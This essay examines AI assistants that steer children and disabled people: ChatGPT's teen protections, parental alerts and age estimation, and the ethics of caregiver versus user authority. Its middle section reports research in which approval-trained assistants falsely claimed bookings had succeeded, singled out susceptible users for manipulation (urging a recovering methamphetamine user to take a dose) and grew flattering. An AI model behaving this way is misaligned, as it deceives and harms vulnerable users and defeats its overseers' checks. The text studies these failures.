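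OpenAI takes a different approach from Anthropic. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, and says they should follow the chain of command instead. A school can more easily predict an assistant that follows a fixed order, while one with more discretion might protect a child in a situation nobody had foreseen, or might misjudge it. Neither company's document guarantees how its models will behave. OpenAI admitted in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully reflect the text, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

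### A school or parent in charge and a child typing

Suppose a school deploys a study assistant and instructs it to praise an autistic boy whenever he reports that he has kept his hands still. The boy asks the assistant to stop. Under both rankings, the school's instruction normally takes priority, whether or not he agreed to the goal. Anthropic forbids using Claude against its own users, which might help him. But the school would reply that it was acting for his benefit, and the model would have little evidence beyond the school's own description.

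Anthropic's honesty rules protect a child much better against being lied to than against a bad goal that the school states openly. If the school told the assistant to promise him that his chats were private while sending them to the principal, the rules would forbid the assistant to comply.

A parent has no rank in either order. A father who builds a homework app for his son counts as the deployer, but if he types into his son's chat, he counts as the user, and the model can't reliably tell him from his son. In ChatGPT, parents can use account settings to control when the app is available and which features work, but they can't write instructions that rank above their child's.

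OpenAI has a separate set of principles for users aged 13 to 17. It previewed the first version with the American Psychological Association and others, according to its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025). It updated the principles in August 2026, when it launched a version of ChatGPT with teen defaults. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the assistant should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The principles also rule out first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic.

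The first version required the model to avoid advice that would help teenagers hide unsafe behavior from their caregivers. That rule is good when a girl asks how to cover up cuts on her arm, but less clear when a gay 16-year-old asks how to keep a relationship private from hostile parents. He describes nothing unsafe, so a sensible reading would allow the model to help him. But his parents might call the relationship unsafe, and a cautious model might treat it as unsafe too.

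Anthropic's text on minors is much shorter. The company requires users of its own Claude app to be at least 18, but acknowledges that children may use Claude through other companies' products. If there are signs that a user is a minor, Claude should lean toward age-appropriate answers, without making unfounded assumptions about age. The constitution therefore leaves most of the details of serving children to the operator, such as a school's software supplier, so a pupil's protection will vary with how carefully the supplier handles them.

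### What a parent can set and what a parent can see

A parent gets no controls over a teenager's ChatGPT account until one of them invites the other to link accounts and the other accepts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can then set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and study hours, when new chats open in study mode and the assistant asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer. The parent can also turn off voice conversations, image generation, saved memories, the health feature and some of the ChatGPT agent's internet access.

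The safeguard that reduces sensitive content is on by default. A parent may be able to switch it off, but the teenager can't. OpenAI can also use a teenager's conversations to improve its models unless the parent turns that setting off, a default that serves the company more directly. Parents who link an account mainly to set a bedtime could easily miss this setting.

Parents can't read the chats or see activity as it happens, and OpenAI's support staff will not give them a transcript. The controls are therefore far less intrusive than a nightly summary of everything a child has asked a household assistant. Teenagers can see which controls are on and ask ChatGPT about them. They can also unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

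Some parental controls don't work as parents might expect. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that teenagers could leave study hours by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message. A button labeled "Show me the answer" also lets them skip the tutoring. This matters less than a failure of quiet hours would, because a teenager who has already spent an hour on a problem may need the answer. Still, a parent who sets study hours is only encouraging a teenager to use the tutoring, not requiring it.

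### When a parent gets an alert

Parents can receive safety notifications about teenagers whose accounts are linked to theirs. When software detects signs that a teenager may be at risk of self-harm, specially trained people review the case before anyone contacts the parent. OpenAI added alerts about disordered eating in August 2026, and people review these too. The company also notifies parents if it permanently closes a teenager's account over conversations about violence. It is gradually introducing notices for when it ends a violent conversation or temporarily suspends an account.

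The alert OpenAI sends to a parent briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest where to get help, but it doesn't include anything the teenager wrote. OpenAI describes in detail what it sends to the parent but doesn't promise to tell the teenager that it has sent an alert. The teenager might first learn of the alert from a parent and conclude that someone has been reading their chats.

When OpenAI launched the alerts, it admitted that they would sometimes go out when there was no real danger, but it thought this better than staying silent (*Presentem el control parental*, 2025, the Catalan edition of the announcement). The argument is persuasive for suicide, where a missed warning can lead to a death and a false alarm usually leads to an awkward talk.

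In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, however, the system rarely sent alerts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered alerts. The institute took this as a sign that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count and reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

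Two alerts in 450 prompts do not give a detection rate, because many of the prompts may not have warranted an alert. OpenAI also warns that alerts may not start until a few hours after two accounts are linked, which could explain some of the missing alerts if the testers began immediately. Still, a parent who reads about safety notifications will probably assume that an explicit statement about suicide triggers one. The institute is right to worry about this false confidence, because a parent who expects an alert may watch their child less closely.

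In the tests, ChatGPT also failed to direct the user to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases that warranted it. The institute called the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute gets some of its funding from the technology industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence. In 2025, Common Sense Media had called the parental controls "a good starting point".

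Other child safety specialists were skeptical before these results came out, saying that OpenAI should first have to prove it can be trusted (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI has started to publish results from its own tests on self-harm, eating disorders and other subjects for users under 18. This helps outsiders follow its progress, but the company still chooses what to measure and report.

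### Estimating a user's age

Teen protections do little for a 13-year-old who gave a false date of birth, so OpenAI runs a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model may use general conversation topics, how and at what times of day someone uses the account, and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the date of birth the user entered, and it can change later.

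Someone whose account moves into the teen version this way gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults can verify through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

Mistaking an adult for a teenager mostly takes some of the adult's time and privacy, though it can also restrict useful answers. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would narrow what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). A 30-year-old locksmith misclassified as a teenager would get poorer answers until he submitted a selfie to verify his age. An adult with an intellectual disability might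 find the verification steps hard to complete without help, and could stay in the teen version longer.

The opposite mistake, treating a child as an adult, is worse. Over many days of testing by the Youth AI Safety Institute, no account registered to an adult moved to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The testers may not have acted like children in other ways, such as the time of day they used the accounts, but a user's statement that she is 13 is better evidence of her age than when she logs on.

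Parents can do little about such errors. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a 16-year-old whose account is linked to a parent's as 18, it notifies both the parent and the teenager and removes the teen protections and parental controls. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that only the teenager can verify the account's age, and advises parents to talk to them about doing so. But a teenager who wants to stay free of controls such as quiet hours has a reason not to verify it.

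### The teenager whose home is unsafe

Alerts rely on the parent to help. Some teenagers harm themselves because a parent hits them, and others expect to be thrown out if their parents learn why they are unhappy. OpenAI does not show parents the conversation itself, which gives some protection, but a violent father who hears that his daughter may be harming herself can still demand to know what she has been saying and to whom.

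She can refuse his invitation to link accounts, though perhaps not if he is standing beside her. She can unlink them later, but he gets a notice that she did. OpenAI's help page lists no exception for a teenager who has told ChatGPT that the linked parent is the danger. Human reviewers could see this in the conversation, so OpenAI could instruct them to withhold the alert and direct the teenager to a child protection service instead.

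Other critics think teenagers can avoid the alerts too easily. Bitdefender, a security company, reports the objection that those most at risk may refuse to link their accounts. Both groups have a point, because the freedom to refuse protects a teenager with a violent father but also lets a suicidal teenager keep kind parents from finding out.

OpenAI already offers adults a feature that could ease the conflict. Trusted Contact lets an adult choose one person whom the company can notify about a serious risk of suicide. Teenagers can choose which parent or guardian to invite, but the parental controls don't let them add an aunt or a school counselor instead. Letting them name another adult would create a new risk, because a predator might persuade a child to choose him. Limiting the choice to people in certain roles, such as school counselors, would reduce that risk.

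### Simulated users and the susceptible few

An assistant's behavior depends partly on rules and settings, but companies also shape it by training the model on judgments of which replies are better. A rater compares or scores replies, and the training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. This is reinforcement with the model as the learner. Most raters have traditionally been paid workers, but users also rate replies with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and their ratings are cheaper and more plentiful.

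In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could go wrong if a company trained a chat assistant on users' approval. The assistant, a small model by today's standards, talked with simulated users instead of real people. A second language model played these users, who had different personalities and problems and rated each conversation. The researchers trained the assistant toward the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process several times.

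The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, in which users wanted emotional support, asked whether they should do something harmful such as drinking heavily, wanted help with a booking, or asked political questions. In the booking conversations, the reservation software sometimes failed. The trained assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they rated the conversation before they could find out. In the support conversations, it encouraged some users' harmful habits.

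The most important finding for vulnerable users was that the assistant learned to identify and manipulate the simulated users who were susceptible to manipulation, even when they made up just 2 percent of the group, while treating the others properly. The researchers had left clues to this susceptibility in what the users wrote. In one example, the assistant told a recovering methamphetamine user that he needed a small dose to get through the week.

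Simple arithmetic shows why a small minority gives so little protection. Suppose manipulation raises a susceptible user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. Manipulating everybody would change the average rating by

0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.84

so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the susceptible 2 percent changes the average by 0.02 × 4 = +0.08. The gain is small, but it is still a gain, and training can find it if the clues are good enough. It would also be easy to overlook. An auditor who read 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36 percent chance of not meeting a single susceptible user.

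Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. They mixed in ordinary safety training, and they used another language model as a judge to remove bad conversations from the training data. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes producing an assistant that manipulated people more subtly. A judge can remove only the manipulation it detects, so training still rewards the rest. Standard tests for toxic language and flattery gave little sign of the damage.

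The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, and no major company trains an assistant on user approval alone. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that happens in real products.

### What later work found with real users

A milder real-world example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become extremely flattering. The company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in trials had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

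In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model, one that told them what they wanted to hear, became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding replies that make users less willing to resolve their conflicts.

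El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing. This suggests that any reward that depends on persuading people can cause the same problem as training on thumbs-up ratings.

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for any that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, though these were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more favorably than others. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that a user had acted on an answer that distorted their values or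 actions, but users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave good ratings.

A rate below one in a thousand is reassuring for a typical user, but much less so across a service with a billion users. The rate is also an average across all users, and Williams and colleagues' experiment suggests looking separately at those most likely to believe or depend on the assistant.

### When an action changes the preferences that judge it

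One response is to train assistants on what people really want instead of what they approve of at the moment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why this is difficult. Most methods for training AI assume that a person's preferences stay fixed, but preferences change, and the assistant can be one of the causes.

Their mathematical model treats a person's preferences, written θ, as part of the situation that the assistant's actions can change. If an action changes θ, there is more than one possible answer to how good the action was, because the person would score it differently under their old preferences than under their new ones.

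Suppose a 14-year-old girl plays in a band. Given her current preferences, an evening at band practice is worth 8 points to her and an evening of chatting with an assistant is worth 3. The assistant can answer her homework question and stop, in which case she goes to practice, or it can flatter her and keep her talking all evening. If it keeps her talking on the first evening, her preferences change, and from then on practice is worth 2 and chatting 9. On the second evening she stays home and chats by choice.

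| What the assistant does | Both evenings judged by her earlier preferences | Both evenings judged by her later preferences | Each evening judged by her preferences at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the homework (practice twice) | 8 + 8 = 16 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Keeps her talking (chat twice) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

The assistant should stop if it follows her earlier preferences, but keep her talking if it follows her later ones. She is not mistaken about the facts in either case, and on the third day she could sincerely say that she was glad she had stayed home.

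The last column is closest to what a company collects when it asks for a rating after every conversation. Over two evenings, stopping scores higher, 16 to 12. But over *n* evenings, stopping earns 8*n* points and keeping her talking earns 3 + 9(*n* − 1), or 9*n* − 6. The totals are equal after six evenings, and keeping her talking scores higher from the seventh onward. An assistant trained to maximize the total over a month would therefore keep her talking, accepting a low score on the first evening in order to change what she enjoys.

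A person's earlier preferences aren't always the right standard for judging an attempt to change them. The numbers in her case could also describe a boy who prefers video games to reading, and a teacher who spends one tedious afternoon getting him interested in a novel. If the boy's earlier preferences were the standard, the teacher shouldn't have bothered. Much of raising a child is changing what the child enjoys, so a rule protecting every existing preference would forbid a lot of ordinary teaching.

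Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring an assistant's actions when preferences can change. Every one either could reward influence that most people would object to or made the assistant too cautious to be useful. One method judges the outcome by the preferences the person would have developed without the assistant's influence. This works well for the girl in the band, who would have gone on enjoying practice, but it requires guessing what those preferences would have been. It also works badly for a lonely boy who, without the assistant, would have come to prefer never going out. Another method accepts only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences considered. This would stop the assistant from flattering the girl, but it would also stop the teacher from recommending the novel.

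When an assistant is trained on users' approval, as when a therapy is judged by parents' ratings, the ratings can improve while the person's life does not. But a parent is rating someone else's behavior, and no therapist adjusts her methods to millions of ratings.

A company could reduce part of the problem by asking for ratings weeks later. A man who arrived at a restaurant and found he had no booking will not give a good rating to the assistant that told him he had one. The delay would not help the girl in the band, because by then she would be judging the conversation by the preferences it had given her.

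## Weighing caregiver goals, autonomy and wellbeing

If software can change what a person wants, the person's approval can't be the only test of whether it should. Someone has to decide whose goals count and who has the last word. Doctors, judges and philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly over medical treatment for children and for adults who can't decide for themselves. There are several answers, and each works badly in some cases. One is that the caregiver should decide, within limits. Another is that the decision should follow the person's best interests, and a third is that it should follow the person's own will, with support in deciding. A fourth is that nobody should use software to steer people in such settings at all.

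### The caregiver decides, within limits

Doctors usually turn to close relatives when an adult patient can't make a decision. *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates* (Brock, 1996) gives several moral reasons for this practice. The patient may have chosen that relative in advance, or a court may have appointed them. Relatives usually know the patient best and care most about the outcome. The decision also affects them more than anyone except the patient.

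These reasons justify different amounts of power. If a daughter decides because she knows her father best, she should choose what he would have wanted, and her own convenience counts only as much as he would have wanted it to. If she decides because she has to live with the result, her tiredness counts in its own right. Brock wrote only about adults, but the distinction is useful for teachers too. A teacher has to live with a boy's humming all day but may have known him for only six weeks, so the second reason can apply more strongly than the first.

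Relatives also know less about a patient's wishes than they think. In several studies that Brock cites, they did little better than chance at predicting which treatments a patient would want, unless the two had discussed the matter. Nobody had shown that doctors or court-appointed guardians did any better, so the findings support asking people about their wishes early, but not replacing their families as decision-makers.

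With children, the dispute is mainly about when an outsider may overrule a parent. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, argued that the state should intervene to prevent harm, not whenever a parent's choice falls short of the child's best interests. *Harm is all you need* gives one reason supporters offer for such a threshold, which is that a parent with three children can't do what is best for each of them and also look after herself. The ethicist Lynn Gillam calls the decisions that the threshold leaves to parents the "zone of parental discretion". *Hearing Parents' Voices*, an article about parents who refuse cochlear implants for their deaf children, describes decisions in this zone as good enough but not optimal.

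The hardest case for this view is a harmless habit that annoys others. Suppose a father can't stand his daughter's humming and sets a home assistant to award her screen time for every silent hour. No court would call that serious harm, so this view permits it, even though it does nothing for her. Defenders can reply that the threshold is meant for outsiders, not for the father. Diekema accepts that a child's best interests are the best guide for decisions about her, so the father can be wrong even when he is within his rights. That is correct, but nothing changes for the girl unless her father realizes his mistake.

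### The person's best interests decide

England and Wales use best interests as the legal test for people aged 16 and over who can't make a particular decision themselves. According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the test is objective. The Act doesn't define best interests but gives the decider a procedure. The decider must consider all the relevant circumstances, none of which has automatic priority, and may not rely on unjustified assumptions about someone's age, appearance, condition or behavior. If the person might be able to decide later, perhaps the decision can wait. The decider should involve the person as far as possible, consult those who care for them, and consider the person's past and present wishes, values, and anything relevant they wrote while they had capacity.

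This differs from substituted judgment, in which the decider tries to choose as the person would have chosen. *Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock, 1989) develops a general theory of such decisions and covers three guides: instructions given in advance, substituted judgment and best interests. In a later article, Brock puts substituted judgment first and uses best interests only when nobody can tell what the patient would have wanted. English law instead treats the person's wishes as one factor among several.

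Suppose a woman with dementia spent her life avoiding parties, and a care home's app now reminds her every afternoon to join the singing. Staff applying substituted judgment would probably leave her in her room. Under the best-interests test, they could bring her along if she now smiles and taps her feet, though they would have to take her old dislike into account.

According to the notes to the Act, a caregiver may not need to consult anyone about whether a person watches television, but should when a series of minor decisions adds up to something significant. A single prompt to sit still is minor, but an app that gives one every five minutes through a six-hour school day gives 72 a day, or nearly 13,000 over 180 school days. The Act wouldn't cover a nine-year-old, but by the same reasoning, whoever sets up the app should treat the prompts as one significant decision.

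An objective test can still conceal the decider's own opinion, since a teacher may sincerely believe that sitting still is best for every child. It's also doubtful whether anyone really applies the test. Saunders (2020) agrees with Diekema that the standard for overruling parents isn't literally the child's best interests, but rejects harm as the replacement. *How should we decide how to treat the child* (Archard, Cave and Brierley, 2023) defends best interests for disputes where parents want a treatment that doctors can't agree to give. A threshold of significant harm would give those parents more power against doctors and courts. Bester's *The best interest standard and children* treats best interests as the basis of duties that hold unless something weightier overrides them, which would leave some room to consider the mother of three.

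### A child who refuses all schooling

The best-interests standard is hardest to apply when what is good for a child now conflicts with what will be good later. Suppose a ten-year-old refuses school, lessons at home and every learning app. Forcing him to study could make him miserable for months, and giving in could leave him unable to read at 20.

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future. Adults have rights that a child can't use yet, such as the right to choose a job or a religion. Feinberg thought others should hold these rights in trust until the child grows up, because someone could violate them before then. Millum (2014) quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. The baby can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated a right to walk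 down the street.

Bandman (2001) explains in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg's trustee protects a child's rights partly against the child. On this view, a ten-year-old should learn to read whether he likes it or not.

Feinberg did not think the right required every possible year of school. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Feinberg accepted the result because two more years made only a minor difference to the children but might decide whether the Amish sect survived. Bandman finds this inconsistent, since leaving school at 14 could end a child's chance of becoming a surgeon. Justice William O. Douglas thought the teenagers themselves had a right to be heard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, the UN Convention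 on the Rights of the Child has since given children who can form their own views a right to express them in all matters that affect them.

Millum rejects Feinberg's argument altogether. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If a man agrees today to lend a colleague his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A young child isn't autonomous yet, so there is no decision to respect, and the rights of the future adult don't settle how to treat the child. The example of the baby is misleading, because cutting off a baby's legs would be wrong even if the baby were never going to walk.

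Parents also cannot keep every option open, since a child can't spend the same hour practicing piano and swimming. Most philosophers who use Feinberg's idea therefore ask only for a reasonable range of options. Millum objects that they then need another argument for which options belong in that range.

That argument is easy to make for the ten-year-old. Almost any life he might choose will go better if he can read, so his parents may insist that he learn, though not necessarily at this school. He may be refusing to go because other children hit him or the noise hurts, and his parents should find out why before they buy an app that rewards attendance. The open-future argument gives much less support to an adult who wants him to hum less, because humming rules out few careers.

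### The person's will and preferences decide, with support

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets this as ruling out best interests as a standard for adults. Under this interpretation, decisions should instead follow the person's "will and preferences", and those who need help deciding should get it, such as information in plain language, a communication aid, or a trusted friend who goes through the options. Adults keep the right to take risks and make mistakes, and they may refuse support at any time.

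The committee wants governments to abolish guardianship and every other system in which someone decides in a disabled person's place. It says that offering support alongside these systems isn't enough. It originally defined them by three features joined by "and". A correction from the United Nations (2018) changed this to "or", so a system now meets the definition if it has any one of the features, such as relying on objective best interests, as English law does.

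The committee's interpretation does not bind governments, and many still use versions of the best-interests standard. The committee was still pressing the point in 2025, when it noted with concern how many disabled people in Finland were under guardianship (compiled in International Disability Alliance, 2025). For disabled children, the convention itself keeps best interests as a primary consideration and requires adults to give children's views weight according to their age and maturity.

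Support can easily turn into instruction. A woman in Meng and colleagues' study of people with cognitive impairment saw a warning that she shouldn't handle an issue and should contact her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. The warning may have protected her, but it didn't help her decide. An assistant that followed the committee's approach would have explained the risk in words she understood and let her choose.

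This position is hardest to apply when nobody can determine what a person wants. The committee says others should then act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences. It doesn't accept severe disability as a reason to stop trying to understand them, even if very few people understand how the person communicates. For example, caregivers who can't tell what a man wants for lunch may still know that he hates surprises and likes being outdoors.

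Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues that the best interpretation can't just be the most accurate one, because interpreting people also changes them. Suppose staff think that a man who can't speak hums because he is bored, so they start playing jazz. A month later he reaches for the speaker. The staff may have helped him develop a liking for jazz. Skowron thinks that offering someone new options may be acceptable, but undermining their confidence is not. How the staff interpret him therefore matters, as well as whether they guess right. Software that infers preferences from behavior needs the same caution, because if it plays jazz all day, it will record him listening to jazz whether or not he likes it.

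When nobody can read a person's wishes, caregivers who try to follow his will may act much like caregivers who judge his interests, because both have to watch how he reacts. The two standards differ more when a wish is clear but unwise, or when wishes have changed. Brock describes a patient with moderate dementia who had earlier said he would not want life-sustaining treatment in such a state. His life now seems pleasant, and he has pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure. The committee would let people write down when their advance instructions start and stop applying, but that helps only those who foresaw that they might change their minds.

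### No steering in such settings

Some people who want to abolish ABA, and some who want face-reading cameras out of schools, would rather forbid a practice than weigh each use of it. A ban doesn't depend on the judgment of people who already have power over pupils and care home residents, who can't easily leave. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes a similarly firm position that no one should give a disabled adult medical treatment without that person's own consent. The "dignity of risk", which Meng and colleagues take from earlier work by Tanis and Lewis, is the milder idea that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks instead of being shielded from everything.

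Self-injury is the hardest case for a ban on steering behavior. A girl who punches herself in the eye may damage her sight before anyone finds out why she does it. Supporters of a ban can reply that adults can help without steering her, for example by holding a cushion in the way, treating an ear infection or turning off a buzzing light. These measures change her surroundings and leave her habits alone, and they should usually come first. But some children keep hurting themselves after every sensible change. Teaching them to do something else is then worth trying, even though it is steering. McComas and colleagues, who are critical of much of their own field, also treat it as non-negotiable that schoolchildren may not physically hurt others.

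Banning particular tools makes more sense than banning all steering in schools, because teachers also steer pupils and a general ban would have to include them. A school loses little, for example, by doing without cameras that score pupils' moods.

### A pupil who rocks and hums

Anyone who rejects a complete ban still has to compare goals. Suppose a pupil rocks and hums during lessons. His teacher wants a quiet room, and he wants to carry on because it helps him concentrate. She could stop him, offer him a break in which he can rock and hum elsewhere, or do nothing. Each response in the table has a score out of 10 for the teacher's goal, the pupil's goal and the pupil's wellbeing. The numbers are invented, only to show how the method of weighing affects the answer.

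| Response | Teacher's goal | Pupil's goal | Pupil's wellbeing | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop him | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4.33 | 6.90 |
| Offer a break | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.33 | 6.15 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 9 | 6 | 5.67 | 3.65 |

With equal weights, the total is the average of the three scores, and the break wins. If the teacher's goal gets 70 percent of the weight, stopping him wins, although nothing about the boy has changed. More generally, suppose the teacher's goal has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally. The totals are then:

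- stop him: 2 + 7*w*
- offer a break: 6.5 − 0.5*w*
- do nothing: 7.5 − 5.5*w*

Doing nothing is best if *w* is below 0.2, the break is best between 0.2 and 0.6, and stopping him is best above 0.6. So a teacher and a parent could disagree quite a lot about the weights and still both choose the break.

A floor can be added so that no response may score below 3 for the pupil's own goal. Stopping him scores 1, so the floor excludes it whatever the weights, and the break wins again with 6.15. A weighted total lets a large gain for the teacher make up for a large loss to the pupil, and a floor limits how far this can go. The choice of floor matters, because a floor of 3 on wellbeing alone would still let the teacher stop him, which scores exactly 3 on that measure.

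Floors can also lead to bad decisions. If a girl wants to keep hitting her head, any response that protects her will score close to zero for her own goal, so the floor for that goal would rule it out. One solution is to apply a safety floor first, then apply the floor for the person's own goal only to the responses that are safe enough.

Scoring goals on different scales can give one goal more weight without anyone deciding that it should have it. If software records quiet on a scale of 0 to 100 and someone adds the other two scores out of 10, the totals are 94 for stopping him, 73 for the break and 35 for doing nothing, and the teacher's goal dominates.

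If nobody measures a goal, it effectively has a weight of zero. A system that only detects humming would compare 9, 6 and 2, and recommend stopping him. The example also leaves out the other pupils' learning. Suppose that scores 8 if the teacher stops him, 7 with a break and 3 if she does nothing. With four equal weights, the break still scores highest at 6.5, but doing nothing drops from second place to last, with 5 compared with 5.25 for stopping him.

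The teacher may also be wrong about her own score. McComas and colleagues take seriously the worry that a child who refuses a task loses teaching time, but they warn that forcing a child to put up with unpleasant conditions can lead to more repetitive behavior or a meltdown, and that a very agitated child learns less. If that happened here, stopping the boy would not deserve a 9 even if the goal were a quiet room.

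### Who sets the goal, measures it and can stop

The example assumes that someone collects the pupil's score and takes it seriously. In practice, this depends on who runs the system.

| System | Sets the goal | Measures success | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA session | Therapist and parents | Therapist and parents | Parents; therapist may override a child's refusal |
| I-Connect at school | Teacher, ideally with pupil | Pupil answers, teacher reviews | Teacher and pupil discuss it once pupil meets the goal |
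| CalmReminder watch | Researchers and mother | Watch and mother | Mother, with a PIN |
| Emotion-reading glasses | Developers | Mostly parents | Child can take them off |
| University heads-up rate | University | Software | University |
| Location watch | Mother | Mother | Mother; child can throw it off |
| Reminder app for cognitive impairment | Developers and family | User at first, later caregivers | User can give up on it, but may need a second person to change a setting |
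| ChatGPT for teenagers | OpenAI, with some parental settings | Mainly OpenAI | Teenager can stop using it or unlink the parent, who gets a notice |

In most of these systems, the people who set the goal also judge whether it was met. Often the user being steered can stop only by physically refusing. The table also shows where a small change would help, such as letting the boy who hums rate his own breaks so that his teacher has at least one measurement that comes from him.

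Meng and colleagues argue that an assistant's design can determine in advance who makes decisions. They think requiring a relative's approval may be appropriate for people with severe impairment, but that requiring it for everyone treats people with mild impairment as if they had no authority over their own lives.

### When an assistant should refuse a caregiver

A chat assistant in such a system gets instructions from a caregiver and objections from the user it is steering. It can follow the instructions, raise the conflict with a human, or decline. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules normally favor the deployer, within limits, so some of what follows would require developers or deployers to add their own instructions.

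An assistant should comply with most of what caregivers ask. Caregivers know things that the assistant can't see, and children complain about plenty that is good for them. If a mother asks it to remind her son to brush his teeth and he grumbles, it should still remind him. The goal plainly benefits him, and a mistake would waste two minutes of his time.

If the user keeps objecting, or the instruction seems to rest on a mistake, the assistant should raise the conflict. Suppose the boy tells it three days in a row that he hums to drown out the ventilation. The assistant should tell his teacher, and it could stop discouraging the humming until she replies, because a few more days of it would do little harm. If the behavior is self-injury, the assistant should instead keep following the safety plan and alert an adult at once, since waiting could be dangerous.

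Sometimes the caregiver who gave the instruction is the wrong person to tell. The UN committee wants third parties to be able to challenge a supporter who isn't following a disabled person's will. Brock thinks doctors and other relatives should try to have a decision-maker replaced whose choices seriously conflict with the patient's important wishes or interests. An assistant can't do this itself, but it could contact someone the deployer named beforehand, such as a school counselor.

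The assistant should refuse any instruction that would require it to threaten, deceive or manipulate the user. The committee lists threats, deception and manipulation, along with fear and aggression, as signs of undue influence by a supporter. Suppose a care home tells an assistant to warn a resident that her daughter won't visit unless she stops humming. The assistant should refuse even if the staff are exhausted, tell them it has refused, and keep helping the resident with everything else. It should also refuse to punish someone by taking away the picture cards they use to communicate, because they would then have no way to object.

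An assistant that declines a parent's request withholds only its own help, and the father who wants silence can still ask his daughter for it himself. Courts have good reason to be more cautious, because they can order treatment or remove a child from home. The threshold for declining can therefore be lower than the one Diekema proposed for the state. Many parents would still say that a company's software has no right to overrule them, and the threshold should not be so low that the assistant disputes routine decisions such as bedtimes. Contacting an outsider should require much better evidence than declining, because a report to a school or social worker can cause a family real trouble over a sentence that the model misread.

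For the ten-year-old who refuses school, an assistant could follow his parents' instruction to encourage reading, as long as it didn't trick him into it. If he told it that classmates were hitting him, it should ask him to tell his parents or offer to tell them itself, since their plan assumes that he is merely unwilling. The man who can't speak will never type an objection, so an assistant could record his reactions and tell the staff if he turned away from the speaker on four afternoons out of five.

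## Consent, refusal and outside checks

An assistant's record that a man turned away from a speaker helps him only if somebody has to act on it. Often nobody does, because the law is mainly concerned with consent, meaning legally valid permission from the person, if competent, or from someone authorized to decide for them. Parents and guardians must be able to consent for others, since otherwise nobody could pull a four-year-old's rotten tooth or enroll a man with severe dementia in a day center. But they can consent without understanding the risks, or because they have no better option, and the person in their care lives with the result.

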